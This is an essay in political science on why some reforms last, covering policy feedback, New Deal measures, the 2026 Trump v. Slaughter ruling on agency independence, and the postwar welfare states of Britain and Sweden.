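In the article *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) and the book *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson explained why some programmes are so hard to remove. Political scientists usually ask how politics produces policies, but Pierson asked how existing policies change politics, which he and others call policy feedback. A policy gives people money, time or skills that they can use to defend it. It also affects what they know and expect, such as whether they see a pension as charity or as something they have earned.

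The process starts when people notice that they benefit. If the losses come first, opponents organise before the reform has supporters. Patashnik gives the Affordable Care Act as an example, since some people lost their old insurance plans before the main subsidies began. An extreme case is a 1988 law that protected elderly Americans from very large medical bills and charged the better-off among them for it. Many of those charged already had such cover through former employers, and they were so angry that Congress repealed most of the law the next year.

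Next, the beneficiaries organise and plan their lives around the policy. Pierson's comparison of pensions in Britain and the United States shows why this takes time. In 1978, Britain began a state pension linked to earnings. When Margaret Thatcher's government cut it back in 1986, few people had drawn much from it, and many had private pensions instead. Americans had been paying into Social Security since the 1930s. When Ronald Reagan's administration proposed sharp cuts for early retirees in 1981, the Senate rejected them by 96 votes to 0.

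After a reform, businesses may invest expecting the new rules to stay. A company that has bought machines, trained staff or built a network to suit a new rule would lose money if the old one returned. It may come to support a law it once opposed, as exporters in South Korea and Taiwan did after their governments imposed trade reform.

An agency with its own staff and income can help a reform last. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges banks for their insurance, so it does not depend on an annual vote of Congress for its budget. An agency that needs a new appropriation every year is easier to underfund. The FDIC's staff also know the subject better than most legislators do, and they notice attempts to weaken the law.

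Finally, opponents must get a repeal past everyone who can block it, which is harder in the United States than in Britain. The same obstacles make it harder to renew a temporary law, as the expiry of the expanded child tax credit shows. They can also harm a permanent reform, because opponents who lack the votes for repeal may still have enough to stop Congress from updating it.

### Airlines and taxes

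Patashnik compared two American reforms in *Reforms at Risk*. Neither followed an economic crash, and both had bipartisan support, so they differ mainly in what happened after they passed.

Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. Congress then let airlines make those choices themselves. Airlines built networks around large hub airports and bought aircraft to match. Low-cost airlines grew, while several famous old ones went bankrupt. The firms that had benefited most from the old rules were therefore weaker or gone, and the survivors had spent billions adapting to the new ones. The board closed at the end of 1984, so no agency had a reason to ask for its powers back.

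The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate of income tax from 50 per cent to 28 per cent. It made up the lost revenue by removing many exemptions and taxing profits on investments at the same rates as other income. Economists liked the bargain, but its benefits were spread over millions of taxpayers, who each gained too little to have much reason to organise. Every industry still had reason to win back its own exemption, and the congressional committees that wrote tax law kept the same powers and dealt with the same lobbyists. Congress raised the top rate to 31 per cent in 1990 and 39.6 per cent in 1993, brought back lower rates for investment profits and added many new exemptions.

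However, the act's limits on tax shelters, investments that people made mainly for the paper losses, are still law. Investors lost money when the shelters collapsed, and the industry that sold them largely disappeared, much as the old airlines did.

Airline deregulation has lasted well beyond 25 years, and airlines still set their own fares. It is less clear that it meets the test of surviving a government of its opponents, because no later government has seriously tried to restore the old system. Patashnik's explanation implies that the reform itself caused this lack of opponents. The same evidence would also fit a reform that was simply a good idea, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

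### How long laws and programmes last

Larger samples give a better idea of how often agencies disappear. In his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared lists of federal organisations from 1923 and 1973 and found that only 27 had disappeared. The comparison misses every agency that Congress created and abolished between those dates, so it makes agencies look safer than they were.

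*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed federal programmes from their creation and found that terminations and major changes were common. Its data cover all 2,059 programmes founded between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. According to Patashnik's summary for the Niskanen Center, in each of its first ten years a programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing form, and about a 1 per cent chance of ending outright. About 15 per cent had ended within 20 years.

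At 4.5 per cent a year, about 37 per cent of programmes would end or change form in their first decade. The figures for outright endings imply that the risk falls after that. At one per cent a year, nearly 10 per cent of programmes would end by year 10, which leaves only about 5 percentage points for the following decade, or roughly 0.6 per cent a year. Path dependence predicts this, but the risk would also fall if some programmes were weak from the start and ended early, even if the survivors became no harder to remove.

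In later work, Ragusa and Birkhead found that a law's chance of repeal rises for about ten years after the president signs it, Patashnik reports. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of closure for federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 also rises and then falls. They suggest that politicians have to learn how an agency performs before they decide to close it. Their model also implies that governments close fewer agencies when deficits are high, because closing one costs money. Since deficits usually follow an economic crisis, an agency created in response to one may be fairly safe in its early years. If so, judging it after two years will overstate its durability, because its risk of closure has yet to peak.

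The risk that a reform will be cut or repealed depends largely on changes of power. Berry and colleagues found that a Congress is most likely to end or cut programmes when its party balance differs greatly from that of the Congress that created them. The number of programmes ended jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration. Ragusa and Birkhead found that repeals are most likely under a united majority that has spent a long time in opposition. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after such a period, and according to the model, a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity would have roughly tripled the chance of repeal.

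Studies seem to disagree about whether support from both parties helps a reform last. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress took longer to amend significant laws written by strong, unified coalitions than those written by diverse ones. Ragusa and Birkhead, by contrast, found that a law passed with only one party's votes is more likely to be repealed than one passed with the same number of votes from both parties.

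The studies measure different outcomes, amendment and repeal. Amendment includes strengthening a law or repairing a clumsy compromise, and a united government can write a law that needs fewer repairs. Repeal usually requires opponents who are still angry, which is more likely when a party voted unanimously against the law. After a crisis, it may be best to pass a reform that has a single clear design and some opposition votes. That is difficult, particularly because parliaments tend to become more divided after banking crises.

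Few of the laws and programmes in these samples were responses to an economic crisis, so the rates are only a starting point for judging crisis reforms. The samples are also all American. In Britain, where repeal is easier, changes of power may matter even more.

### Failure without repeal

These studies mostly count changes in the law. A reform can also stop working while its text stays the same, or lose its legal force without a vote in the legislature.

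The simplest way to weaken a reform without repealing it is to cut its budget. A law that requires bank inspections has little effect if there are too few inspectors, and a budget cut attracts less attention than a repeal. Officials can also keep the budget and stop enforcing the rule, as Latin American governments did with their labour laws in the 1990s. Irish regulators had more money while they were doing less to restrain the banks, so researchers should check both budgets and enforcement.

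Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. One example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a product of the Depression. Congress set up the regulatory system in 1938 to bring order to a young industry that was losing money. Over the next forty years, the board admitted no new airlines to the main long-distance routes, although many applied. The rules remained in force, and they protected established airlines from competition at passengers' expense.

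Courts can end a measure that legislators or officials would have kept. In August 2021 the US Supreme Court stopped the federal pandemic ban on evicting tenants because Congress had not clearly given the public health agency the power to impose it. Emergency measures are particularly vulnerable because officials in a hurry often rely on old laws written for other purposes. Maltzman and Shipan found that court decisions also affect whether Congress later amends a law.

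The last way is drift, in which circumstances change and nobody updates the rule. Galvin and Hacker argue that drift can have political effects, just as a new policy can. The federal minimum wage is a possible example. After the last increase, to $7.25 an hour in 2009, campaigners turned to the states, and about thirty now have a higher minimum. Workers in those states gain little from a modest federal increase, so the people best placed to demand one have less reason to.

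## The New Deal

Between 1933 and 1938 Congress enacted the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief, recovery and reform. Its measures are now about ninety years old, so enough time has passed to see which of them lasted.

Real output fell by 29 per cent between 1929 and 1933 and consumer prices by 25 per cent, while unemployment rose from about 4 per cent to 25 per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *How Bad Was the Great Depression?* About 7,000 banks, nearly a third of the total, failed, and their depositors had no federal insurance. The unemployment figure excludes people who had lost most but not all of their work. The grandfather of David Wheelock, the economist who presents these figures, managed a gas plant in West Virginia. When it closed, the company kept him on as a part-time night watchman, so he did not count as unemployed.

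Wall Street crashed in October 1929, but the major reforms came only after Roosevelt took office in March 1933. Herbert Hoover, his Republican predecessor, also responded to the crisis. In 1932, for example, Congress set up a corporation at Hoover's request to lend to troubled banks. Two smaller laws from that year are still in force. One created regional banks to finance mortgage lenders, and the other stopped federal judges from issuing most injunctions against strikes.

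The delay of more than three years fits the claim that only very bad times bring reform. Output fell by 8.6 per cent in 1930, 6.5 per cent in 1931 and 13.1 per cent in 1932, according to a Cengage Learning (2014) textbook, and the major laws came only after all three falls. But the electoral calendar could also explain the delay. Voters could not replace Hoover until November 1932, and Roosevelt then had to wait four months to take office while another wave of bank failures spread. Britain, where a government can fall at any time, changed its government in August 1931.

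### The fate of each measure

The Republicans, the New Deal's main opponents, next held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1953 and 1954. Any New Deal measure still in force then had to survive a government able to repeal it.

| Measure | Enacted | Still law after 10 and 25 years? | Survived its opponents? | Coverage, then and now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Industrial Recovery Act | June 1933 | No. The Supreme Court struck it down in May 1935 | Ended before the test | About 96% of industry at its peak; none since 1935 |
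| First Agricultural Adjustment Act | May 1933 | No. The Court struck it down in January 1936, and Congress replaced it | The replacement did | Major crops; federal farm support continues |
| Emergency job programmes | 1933–35 | No. The last closed in 1943 | Ended before the test | Over 3 million jobs in 1938 in the largest programme; none now |
| Deposit insurance | June 1933 | Yes | Yes | About 90% of commercial banks in 1934; over 99% of deposit accounts now fall within the limit |
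| Separation of commercial and investment banking | June 1933 | Yes | Until 1999 | Large banks had to choose one business; since 1999 one company may own both |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | June 1934 | Yes | Yes | Stock exchanges and listed companies at first; many unlisted companies too since 1964 |
| Wagner Act (union rights) | July 1935 | Yes, but Congress cut it back in 1947 | In part | Unions had about a third of private-sector workers in the mid-1950s and have about 6% now |
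| Social Security pensions | August 1935 | Yes | Yes | About half of all jobs in 1935; over 90% of workers now |

The National Industrial Recovery Act, which Roosevelt called perhaps the most important law Congress had ever enacted, lasted less than two years. It let each industry write a "code of fair competition" governing how its firms produced and competed. In return, every code had to include a minimum wage, a limit on hours and the right to join a union. A Brooklyn poultry business prosecuted under its industry's code appealed to the Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously that Congress had given the president too much lawmaking power and had regulated trade that was not interstate. The code system was due to expire three weeks later, and Congress had not yet agreed to renew it.

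The first Agricultural Adjustment Act paid farmers to grow less so that prices would rise. The Court struck it down six to three because a tax on food processors paid for a scheme to control farming, which the majority considered a matter for the states. Within two months Congress was paying farmers to conserve soil instead, which also meant planting less of the surplus crops. A second Agricultural Adjustment Act followed in 1938, and parts of it are still permanent law. The 1933 statute therefore failed the ten-year test, but federal support for farmers passed it.

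The Works Progress Administration, the largest of the New Deal job programmes, employed about 8.5 million people between 1935 and 1943 on roads, schools and other public works. It ended because the war had cut unemployment to about 2 per cent by 1943, leaving almost nobody for it to employ. It was not a durable reform, though it had largely done its job. No permanent federal guarantee of work replaced it, so the unemployed had nothing similar to turn to in later recessions.

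Deposit insurance has protected savers since it began in January 1934. Nine insured banks failed that year, compared with about 4,000 banks in 1933. The idea was older than the crash, and Roosevelt had doubts about it.

Regulators weakened the separation of commercial and investment banking before Congress ended it. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let subsidiaries of companies that owned banks earn a small share of their revenue from underwriting securities, and by 1996 it had raised the limit to 25 per cent. In 1999 large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to allow full combinations, partly recognising what regulators had already permitted.

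### Why farm policy survived and industrial policy did not

The Court struck down both recovery laws, but Congress replaced only the farm law. This is odd if organised interests get what they want, because industry was far better organised than farming in 1933. In *State Capacity and Economic Intervention in the Early New Deal*, Skocpol and Finegold (1982) attribute the difference to what the government was able to administer. They argue that a government can carry out an ambitious policy only if it has, or can quickly assemble, officials who know the field.

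The federal government had almost no administrative capacity to manage industry. Roosevelt gave the new National Recovery Administration to General Hugh Johnson, who had to build a staff of over 3,000 from nothing. The government knew little about how industries worked, so most of Johnson's deputies came from business, sometimes from the industry whose code they were negotiating. Trade associations then supplied most of the people who ran the codes. Workers had representatives on fewer than 10 per cent of the code authorities, and consumers on about 2 per cent.

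The industry codes looked like a victory for business, but they soon caused conflict. Almost any group of firms could call itself an industry, so the codes overlapped and some companies received conflicting orders. Large firms fought small ones, and manufacturers fought distributors, inside an agency that had no authority of its own to settle their disputes. Cotton manufacturers, who had written the first code, found by 1934 that they could not keep prices steady unless somebody watched the statistics and ordered production cuts early. They feared that this person would be a government expert, so they preferred unstable prices. By 1935 many of the businessmen who had asked for the law no longer wanted it.

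The farm programme also began badly. Its administrator, George Peek, wanted to fix prices and sell surpluses abroad, while Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace wanted farmers to produce less. Peek insisted on his own parallel sections for wheat, cotton, and corn and hogs, so two sets of officials were responsible for the same crops. But the programme was part of the Department of Agriculture, which Skocpol and Finegold call "an island of state strength in an ocean of weakness". The department's economists had the years of crop records needed to work out how much each farmer should cut. Its Extension Service already had people in the countryside who could organise local committees of farmers. After Wallace and Roosevelt forced Peek out, his successor merged the rival sections. By 1935 a planning division was working on soil conservation, so Congress had a substitute ready when the Court ruled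 against the programme.

Skocpol and Finegold consider the objection that farms are easier to regulate than factories. They concede that farmers make their main decisions once a year, but reply that there were millions of farmers and only a small number of large firms in many industries, so the two were about equally hard to regulate. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because the government was paying farmers to take part while mostly asking manufacturers to obey rules, and the money alone would have won the farm programme some support. The sociologist William Domhoff objects more broadly to Skocpol's account of the New Deal, and gives large landowners and corporate leaders much more credit for it than he gives officials.

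The other measures give some support to the argument about state capacity. The Securities and Exchange Commission took over staff from the Federal Trade Commission, which had administered a securities law for a year. Social Security relied on the Post Office to distribute and collect millions of applications for account numbers. But the Works Progress Administration closed even though it was huge and capable. State capacity seems to explain which programmes worked well enough to be worth keeping, but not which of those Congress kept.

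### An election, a court and a payroll tax

The 1936 election gave voters a chance to reject the New Deal. Alf Landon, the Republican candidate, called the new pension law "unjust, unworkable, stupidly drafted and wastefully financed". Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states, and Democrats won more than three-quarters of the seats in each house of Congress. This victory protected the laws of 1935 from repeal until administrators had time to put them into practice.

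The Supreme Court still threatened the New Deal. In early 1937 Roosevelt asked Congress for power to appoint up to six more justices. Congress refused, but the Court upheld a state minimum wage in March, the Wagner Act in April by five votes to four, and Social Security in May. Justice Owen Roberts, whose vote decided several of these cases, had voted privately on the minimum wage in December 1936, after the election but before Roosevelt announced his plan, so the plan cannot explain that vote. The election might, although historians disagree about whether politics influenced him at all. By 1941 Roosevelt had filled seven of the nine seats, and the Court was no longer likely to return to its rulings of 1935.

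Social Security had further protection because workers paid for it. From 1937 the government taxed their wages, and they came to regard the pension as something they had earned. Roosevelt intended this. When a visitor complained in 1941 that the tax was bad economics, he replied that with the tax in place "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". People on the job programmes had no such claim, since they left as soon as they found other work.

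Social Security pensions took a long time to become a strong entitlement. A study made ten years after the 1935 Act would have found a small scheme losing ground to inflation. At the end of 1945 only about 1.3 million people were drawing monthly benefits, which had not risen with prices, and until about 1950 more old people received means-tested assistance than Social Security pensions. Congress then raised benefits by an average of 77 per cent and extended coverage to about ten million more workers. When the Republicans gained the power to repeal the programme, they instead extended it again, in 1954, to many farmers and others it had left out.

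### Did only the later reforms last?

Historians often divide the New Deal into a first wave, in 1933 and 1934, and a second, from 1935 to 1938. The first wave included the two recovery laws that the Supreme Court struck down, and the second produced Social Security, the Wagner Act and the minimum wage. These examples are not enough to conclude that emergency laws fail and that reforms last only when legislators write them after the worst has passed.

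Congress wrote the recovery laws hastily, and so loosely that the executive could do almost anything with them. The farm programme lasted in its later forms. Deposit insurance began as a temporary scheme, and Congress made it permanent in 1935. The drafters of Social Security had a year to work on it, and they took the Supreme Court's recent rulings into account.

But the dates do not fit this explanation well enough. Deposit insurance, the separation of the banks and the Securities and Exchange Commission all came from the first wave, and each lasted more than sixty years. The second wave included the Works Progress Administration, which ended after eight years, and a 1935 law regulating the coal industry, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1936. It is also doubtful that the worst had passed for workers by 1935, when about a fifth of them still had no ordinary job.

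The purpose of a New Deal measure is a better predictor of whether it lasted than when it was enacted. The measures that disappeared were mostly meant to end the slump by raising prices or hiring the unemployed. Most of those that lasted were meant to change how banks, stock markets, employers or pensions worked in good times and bad. Farm support is an exception, since it began as a recovery measure but gained a permanent constituency.

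The measures meant to end the slump may have done little to end it. Lee (1982) attributes the mid-1930s boom mainly to money supply growth of more than 13 per cent a year between 1934 and 1936, which he does not credit to deliberate policy. If the industrial codes had visibly restored prosperity, Congress might have found a way to keep them. Skocpol (1980) notes that the New Deal never achieved full recovery and that its more radical supporters could not carry out a "truly social-democratic program", though reformers in Sweden came much closer.

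### The same depression in four countries

If the Depression had determined which reforms followed, the countries it hit should have ended up with similar institutions. Comparing them is an imperfect test because they did not suffer equally. According to an Econlib encyclopedia article, the slump in Britain and the Nordic countries was shorter and milder than the American one, without the same banking crises. Germany is the closest match to the United States, since Skocpol and Finegold name the two as the industrial economies that the Depression hit hardest.

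Germany's broad coalition government fell in March 1930 after its parties could not agree on how to pay for unemployment insurance, a dispute close to a war of attrition. Later chancellors cut spending by emergency decree while registered unemployment rose to about six million. Hitler took power in January 1933 and abolished independent trade unions within four months. A 1934 law set up general supervision of banks and remained the basis of West German banking regulation until 1961.

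Britain's Labour government also broke up over unemployment insurance, in August 1931, when ministers could not agree on cutting the benefit. The Conservative-dominated coalition that followed made the cut, left the gold standard in September and introduced a general tariff in 1932. It built few new institutions. No large British bank had failed, and the country already had unemployment insurance and contributory pensions, so Britain either did not have or had partly dealt with the problems that the American reforms addressed.

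Sweden's Social Democrats came to power in 1932 without a majority. In May 1933 they made a deal with the Agrarian Party, which represented farmers. The farmers got price supports, and the Social Democrats got public works that paid normal wages. The Social Democrats had wanted this for years, because the relief works Sweden had run since 1914 paid less, and two of their earlier governments had fallen in disputes over the rules for those works. The Social Democrats led almost every government until 1976.

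All four countries gave up the free movement of gold or foreign currency, and all intervened to hold up farm prices. Britain guaranteed a price for wheat in 1932, and Germany began fixing farm prices in 1933. Falling prices were much the same problem everywhere, and very different governments tried similar solutions. But their policies on unions had nothing in common. The American government protected unions, the German government destroyed them, and the British government left the law as it was.

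The crisis therefore seems to have pushed every government towards more control of markets, without settling who would control them or for whose benefit. Coalitions that already existed, or that politicians built, better explain those outcomes. A comparison of only four countries, each with a different history of parties and welfare laws, cannot show how much depended on the choices of 1932 and 1933 and how much on what came before.

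### The Wagner Act and *Trump v. Slaughter*

The American settlement has proved weakest in its protection of unions. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave most private-sector workers the right to organise and required employers to bargain with the union that a majority had chosen. It also set up the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to run elections and rule on complaints. After Republicans won Congress in 1946, they and many southern Democrats passed the Taft-Hartley Act over President Truman's veto in 1947. The act banned agreements to hire only union members, restricted sympathy boycotts and let states forbid contracts that make every worker pay union fees, as 26 states now do.

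Most of the decline in union membership came later, as employment moved out of manufacturing and employers learned to fight organising drives. Congress never raised the National Labor Relations Act's modest penalties enough to deter them. The right to organise is still law, but the act has drifted far from its stated aim of encouraging collective bargaining.

The labour board's independence also dates from 1935. In 1933 Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a legal cause. On 27 May 1935, the day it struck down the industrial codes, the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that Congress could forbid such dismissals. It reasoned that the commission's work was more like a court's or a legislature's than the president's. Less than six weeks later the Wagner Act gave members of the labour board similar protection.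 Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress created many later agencies assuming they would be partly independent of the White House.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three.

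Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove those who exercise it for him. In the majority's view, the FTC plainly exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, judges cases under them and sues companies on behalf of the United States. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied for decades on the 1935 ruling in *Humphrey's Executor* when it designed agencies. The majority answered that independence from the president was the problem, and overruled what remained of that decision. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that independent agencies go back to 1887.

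The majority left the Federal Reserve out of its ruling. On the same day, the Court sided with Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that decision as narrow, based on Trump's failure to let her answer the charges against her. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes it more broadly, as upholding the governors' removal protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

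*Slaughter* formally applies only to FTC commissioners, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The labour board is almost certainly one of them. Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member whom Trump fired in January 2025, still had a case pending in August 2026, but *2026 NLRB Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, predicts that she will lose. The Securities and Exchange Commission is also exposed, because its 1934 statute does not protect its members from removal. Their independence rested on a shared assumption that they had this protection.

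Congress could take powers back from these agencies, but the president could veto such a law. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, acknowledged that Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to do it. He and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have granted the powers if the agencies had not been independent. The agencies have now kept the powers but lost the independence, which nobody in 1935 intended.

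Wilcox's dismissal also showed how a president can stop an agency without repealing any law. It left the labour board with two members, when it needs three to decide cases, and by late August 2025 the board had one. McNees' *NLRB 2025 Year End Review* counts 86 decisions in contested cases that year, 67 per cent fewer than in 2024. The board regained its quorum in January 2026. In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican, James Macy, and a second term for the one Democrat, David Prouty.

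By tradition the board overturns important precedents only with three votes, which the Republicans now have. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that in September they overturned their first precedent, which had given workers some leeway for angry outbursts during protected activity. An analysis by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, finds that the agency has become substantially more likely to dismiss complaints against employers. Boards of both parties have long reversed each other's decisions, but a new president may no longer have to wait for members' terms to expire.

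In June 2026 the House passed a bill with votes from both parties. It would require employers to start bargaining within ten days of a new union's request. If 90 days of talks and then mediation failed, an arbitrator would set the first contract. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke calls the bill's fate in the Senate uncertain.

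## The postwar welfare states

The New Deal followed the worst slump in American history, whereas the welfare states that European governments built in the 1940s followed a war. Both are equally famous examples of reform after a crisis, but the welfare states are evidence about economic crises only to the extent that an economic crisis helped to cause them.

In Britain, the best-known case, the economy was not in crisis when politicians planned the reforms. War production had raised output by about a quarter since 1938, and almost everyone who could work had a job. Britain ran short of money in August 1945, when the United States ended Lend-Lease, its wartime aid programme, and Britain had to ask for a loan. By then the Labour Party had won an election on promises of reform. France fits the definition of an economic crisis better, since its output in 1944 was about half its 1938 level.

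Historians give four main explanations for the reforms. Voters remembered the unemployment of the 1930s and feared its return. The war created enormous needs, along with the taxes and officials to meet them. Labour and social democratic parties had become strong enough to govern. Many of the programmes also extended older ones. Germany had had compulsory sickness insurance since 1883, and Britain had introduced state pensions in 1908 and health and unemployment insurance in 1911.

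The Depression does not seem to have been the main cause, because the United States had one of the deepest slumps and built one of the smallest welfare states, while Sweden had a mild slump and built one of the largest. The other three explanations are harder to tell apart. If war was the main cause, neutral countries should have lagged behind. If labour parties were, conservative governments should have done little. If the older programmes were, reform would probably have come without an emergency, but later.

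### Britain from 1942 to 1948

In 1941 Winston Churchill's coalition government asked William Beveridge, an economist who had helped to design the unemployment insurance of 1911, to review Britain's benefits. Ministers expected him only to tidy up the existing schemes, but Beveridge (1942) wrote in the *Beveridge Report* that it was "a time for revolutions, not for patching". He argued that the war gave planners an opportunity to act without being restricted by the interests that had grown up around the old schemes.

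Under Beveridge's plan, everyone of working age would pay the same weekly contribution and receive the same benefit when unemployed, sick or retired. The benefit would be enough to live on, with no means test. The plan assumed that the government would also pay allowances for children, provide health care for everyone and prevent mass unemployment. The public bought half a million copies of the plan, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Social Insurance and Allied Services published*.

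Churchill did not want to make expensive promises before the war was won. In February 1943 about 120 MPs, most of them Labour, voted against the government because its commitment to the Beveridge plan was too vague. In 1944 ministers published white papers (statements of intended policy) on health, employment and social insurance. The Depression's influence on the programme was clearest in the employment paper, in which the government accepted that it should keep employment high and stable.

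Parliament approved the first of the new benefits, family allowances, in June 1945, under the mainly Conservative caretaker government that Churchill led after the coalition broke up. The allowance was five shillings a week for each child after the first, although Beveridge had proposed eight. In July Labour won 393 of the 640 seats in the House of Commons. The new government passed the National Insurance Act and the National Health Service Act in 1946, and both schemes began on 5 July 1948.

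The election probably decided the form of the health service more than its existence. The 1944 white paper, which a Conservative health minister presented, had already promised free care for everyone. It would have left the charitable hospitals independent and put the council hospitals under joint boards of local authorities. Labour's minister, Aneurin Bevan, nationalised nearly all the hospitals instead, and the Conservatives voted against his bill. By Capoccia and Kelemen's measure, the election was a far more critical juncture for hospital ownership than for free care.

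The health service also kept much of the old structure. Hospitals, family doctors and local authority services such as home nursing had separate administrations. The councils that ran the family doctor service did much the same work as the 1911 scheme's insurance committees, which a royal commission had wanted to abolish in 1926. *The Guillebaud Report* (Guillebaud, Cook and colleagues, 1956), an official inquiry into the cost of the service, concluded that this three-part structure was mainly the outcome of a century of gradual development.

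ScienceNordic's *Warfare spurred on the welfare state in the 20th century* reports that the historian David Edgerton considers it largely a myth that Britain created its welfare state during the Second World War. He thinks the First World War did more to expand it, and that health services were the main addition of the 1940s. This is a useful correction, but it understates the change for people whom the old schemes had left out. The health insurance of 1911 covered workers but not their wives or children, and it generally did not pay for hospital treatment.

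Some wartime plans were never carried out. The Education Act of 1944 required young people who had left school to study part-time at county colleges until they were 18, but ministers never brought the requirement into force. Parliament had made a similar promise in 1918, and spending cuts had ended it almost everywhere within a few years. Unlike pensioners, the teenagers who would have attended could not vote, and employers would have lost their labour for a day a week.

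### How much war explains

War could lead to welfare reform in several ways. Disabled soldiers, widows and orphans need support, and local charities cannot cope with millions of them. The political scientist Philipp Rehm adds that bombing and inflation put the rich as well as the poor at risk, so more people want insurance. Governments also raise new taxes and build ministries to run the war, and can use both for welfare afterwards.

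Family allowances are the simplest test because most countries adopted them within a short period. In *War and the adoption of family allowances*, Obinger and Schmitt (2024) studied 18 countries from the 1920s to 1970. They estimated that the odds of a country without allowances introducing them in a given year were more than six times higher during the Second World War and the three years after it than at other times. The effect was much stronger after the fighting than during it.

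Their results do not favour the labour-party explanation. In most versions of the analysis, countries with a right-wing head of government had about five times the odds of adopting family allowances. Some of these governments wanted more soldiers. In 1937 the French politician Paul Reynaud warned that 41 million French people faced 67 million Germans and 43 million Italians. Two years later France enacted a family code to raise the birth rate. Mussolini's Italy also tried to raise its birth rate, by taxing bachelors and paying parents. France, Germany and Italy all had family allowances before the war.

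Obinger and Schmitt also scored how hard the war hit each country, based on the war's length, the share of the population killed, and fighting or occupation at home. Once they controlled for the war's timing, the score made no significant difference to whether a country adopted family allowances. However, *Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State* (Obinger, Schmitt and Seelkopf 2022) reviews studies in which the intensity of war, not just its occurrence, drove welfare legislation, including laws on pensions and health care.

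They also report that the countries the war hit hardest spent more on social programmes until the late 1960s. The estimates cover 18 countries and allow for national income, trade, the number of old people, the strength of left-wing parties in government and the age of the welfare state. According to ScienceNordic, moving one unit up the index of war intensity, roughly from Norway to Italy, added 1.14 per cent of GDP to social spending, when the average was 8.5 per cent. The effect disappeared about 25 years after the war.

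Part of this effect is the cost of the war itself. The spending totals include pensions for war victims, which in 1950 made up between zero and over 30 per cent of social spending, depending on the country. These payments shrink as the recipients die, so they would produce a rise that fades over a generation even if the war had not changed attitudes to welfare. But the war also led governments to create programmes for civilians, so war pensions cannot explain the whole rise.

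The evidence on taxes is stronger. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) collected top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. Mobilising a mass army for war raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, depending on the method. They found no evidence that high inequality or a wider franchise raised it. Scheve and Stasavage (2012) had reached a similar result for inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000.

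They attribute the increases to the argument that, in fairness, a state that conscripts poor men's lives should also conscript rich men's money. Canada's government announced conscription in May 1917 and introduced an income tax bill in July, although its finance minister had rejected an income tax in April. The need for revenue explains the pattern less well, because the most financially desperate countries did not tax the rich most.

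In Britain, someone with an income of £10,000 a year paid 8 per cent of it in tax in 1913, 43 per cent in 1918 and still 39 per cent in 1937. This is a clear example of Peacock and Wiseman's displacement effect. By 1941 the figure was 68 per cent, while someone on £100 paid 19 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 1913.

Labour parties may have mattered in combination with war. Under one of Scheve and Stasavage's two main methods, mobilisation raised the top rate by about 11 points without a left-wing government and by about 27 with one. The other method gave a similar but much less certain difference. Neither method showed much effect of left-wing governments in peacetime.

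All these estimates rest mostly on two wars that hit many countries at once. Treating 18 or 20 countries as separate cases overstates the evidence, because anything else that happened across the West in the late 1940s would show up as an effect of war.

### Neutral Sweden

Sweden fought in neither world war, yet it adopted similar programmes at about the same time as Britain. In 1946 and 1947 its parliament approved a flat-rate pension well above the old one and an allowance for every child, and both began in 1948. Government commissions had kept preparing reforms throughout the war.

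A defender of the war explanation can reply that the war also affected neutral countries. Sweden called up soldiers, paid allowances to their families from 1939 and raised its top income tax rate from about 19 to 24 per cent in a year. Trade collapsed and prices rose. Obinger and Schmitt make the same point about neutral countries in general, and conclude that the wider wartime crisis prompted family allowances more than the fighting did.

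If, as in that reply, war affects every country near it, almost no Western country is left to show what would have happened without a war. The claim also shifts from mass armies and sacrifice to shortages and inflation, which are closer to an economic crisis.

Sweden's prewar politics are a simpler explanation for its postwar reforms. The country had set up a pension scheme for nearly the whole population in 1913, and its Social Democrats had governed almost continuously since their deal with the farmers' party in the 1930s. They had the votes and the plans before the war and would probably have passed similar laws without it. War seems to explain the timing of the reforms and the level of taxes on the rich better than it explains why welfare states exist.

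### Truman's health plan

The United States mobilised a huge army and taxed its rich heavily, but it did not get national health insurance. President Harry Truman asked Congress for it in November 1945. Under his plan, workers and employers would pay into a federal fund, which would cover doctors' and hospital bills. Neither house ever voted on the plan.

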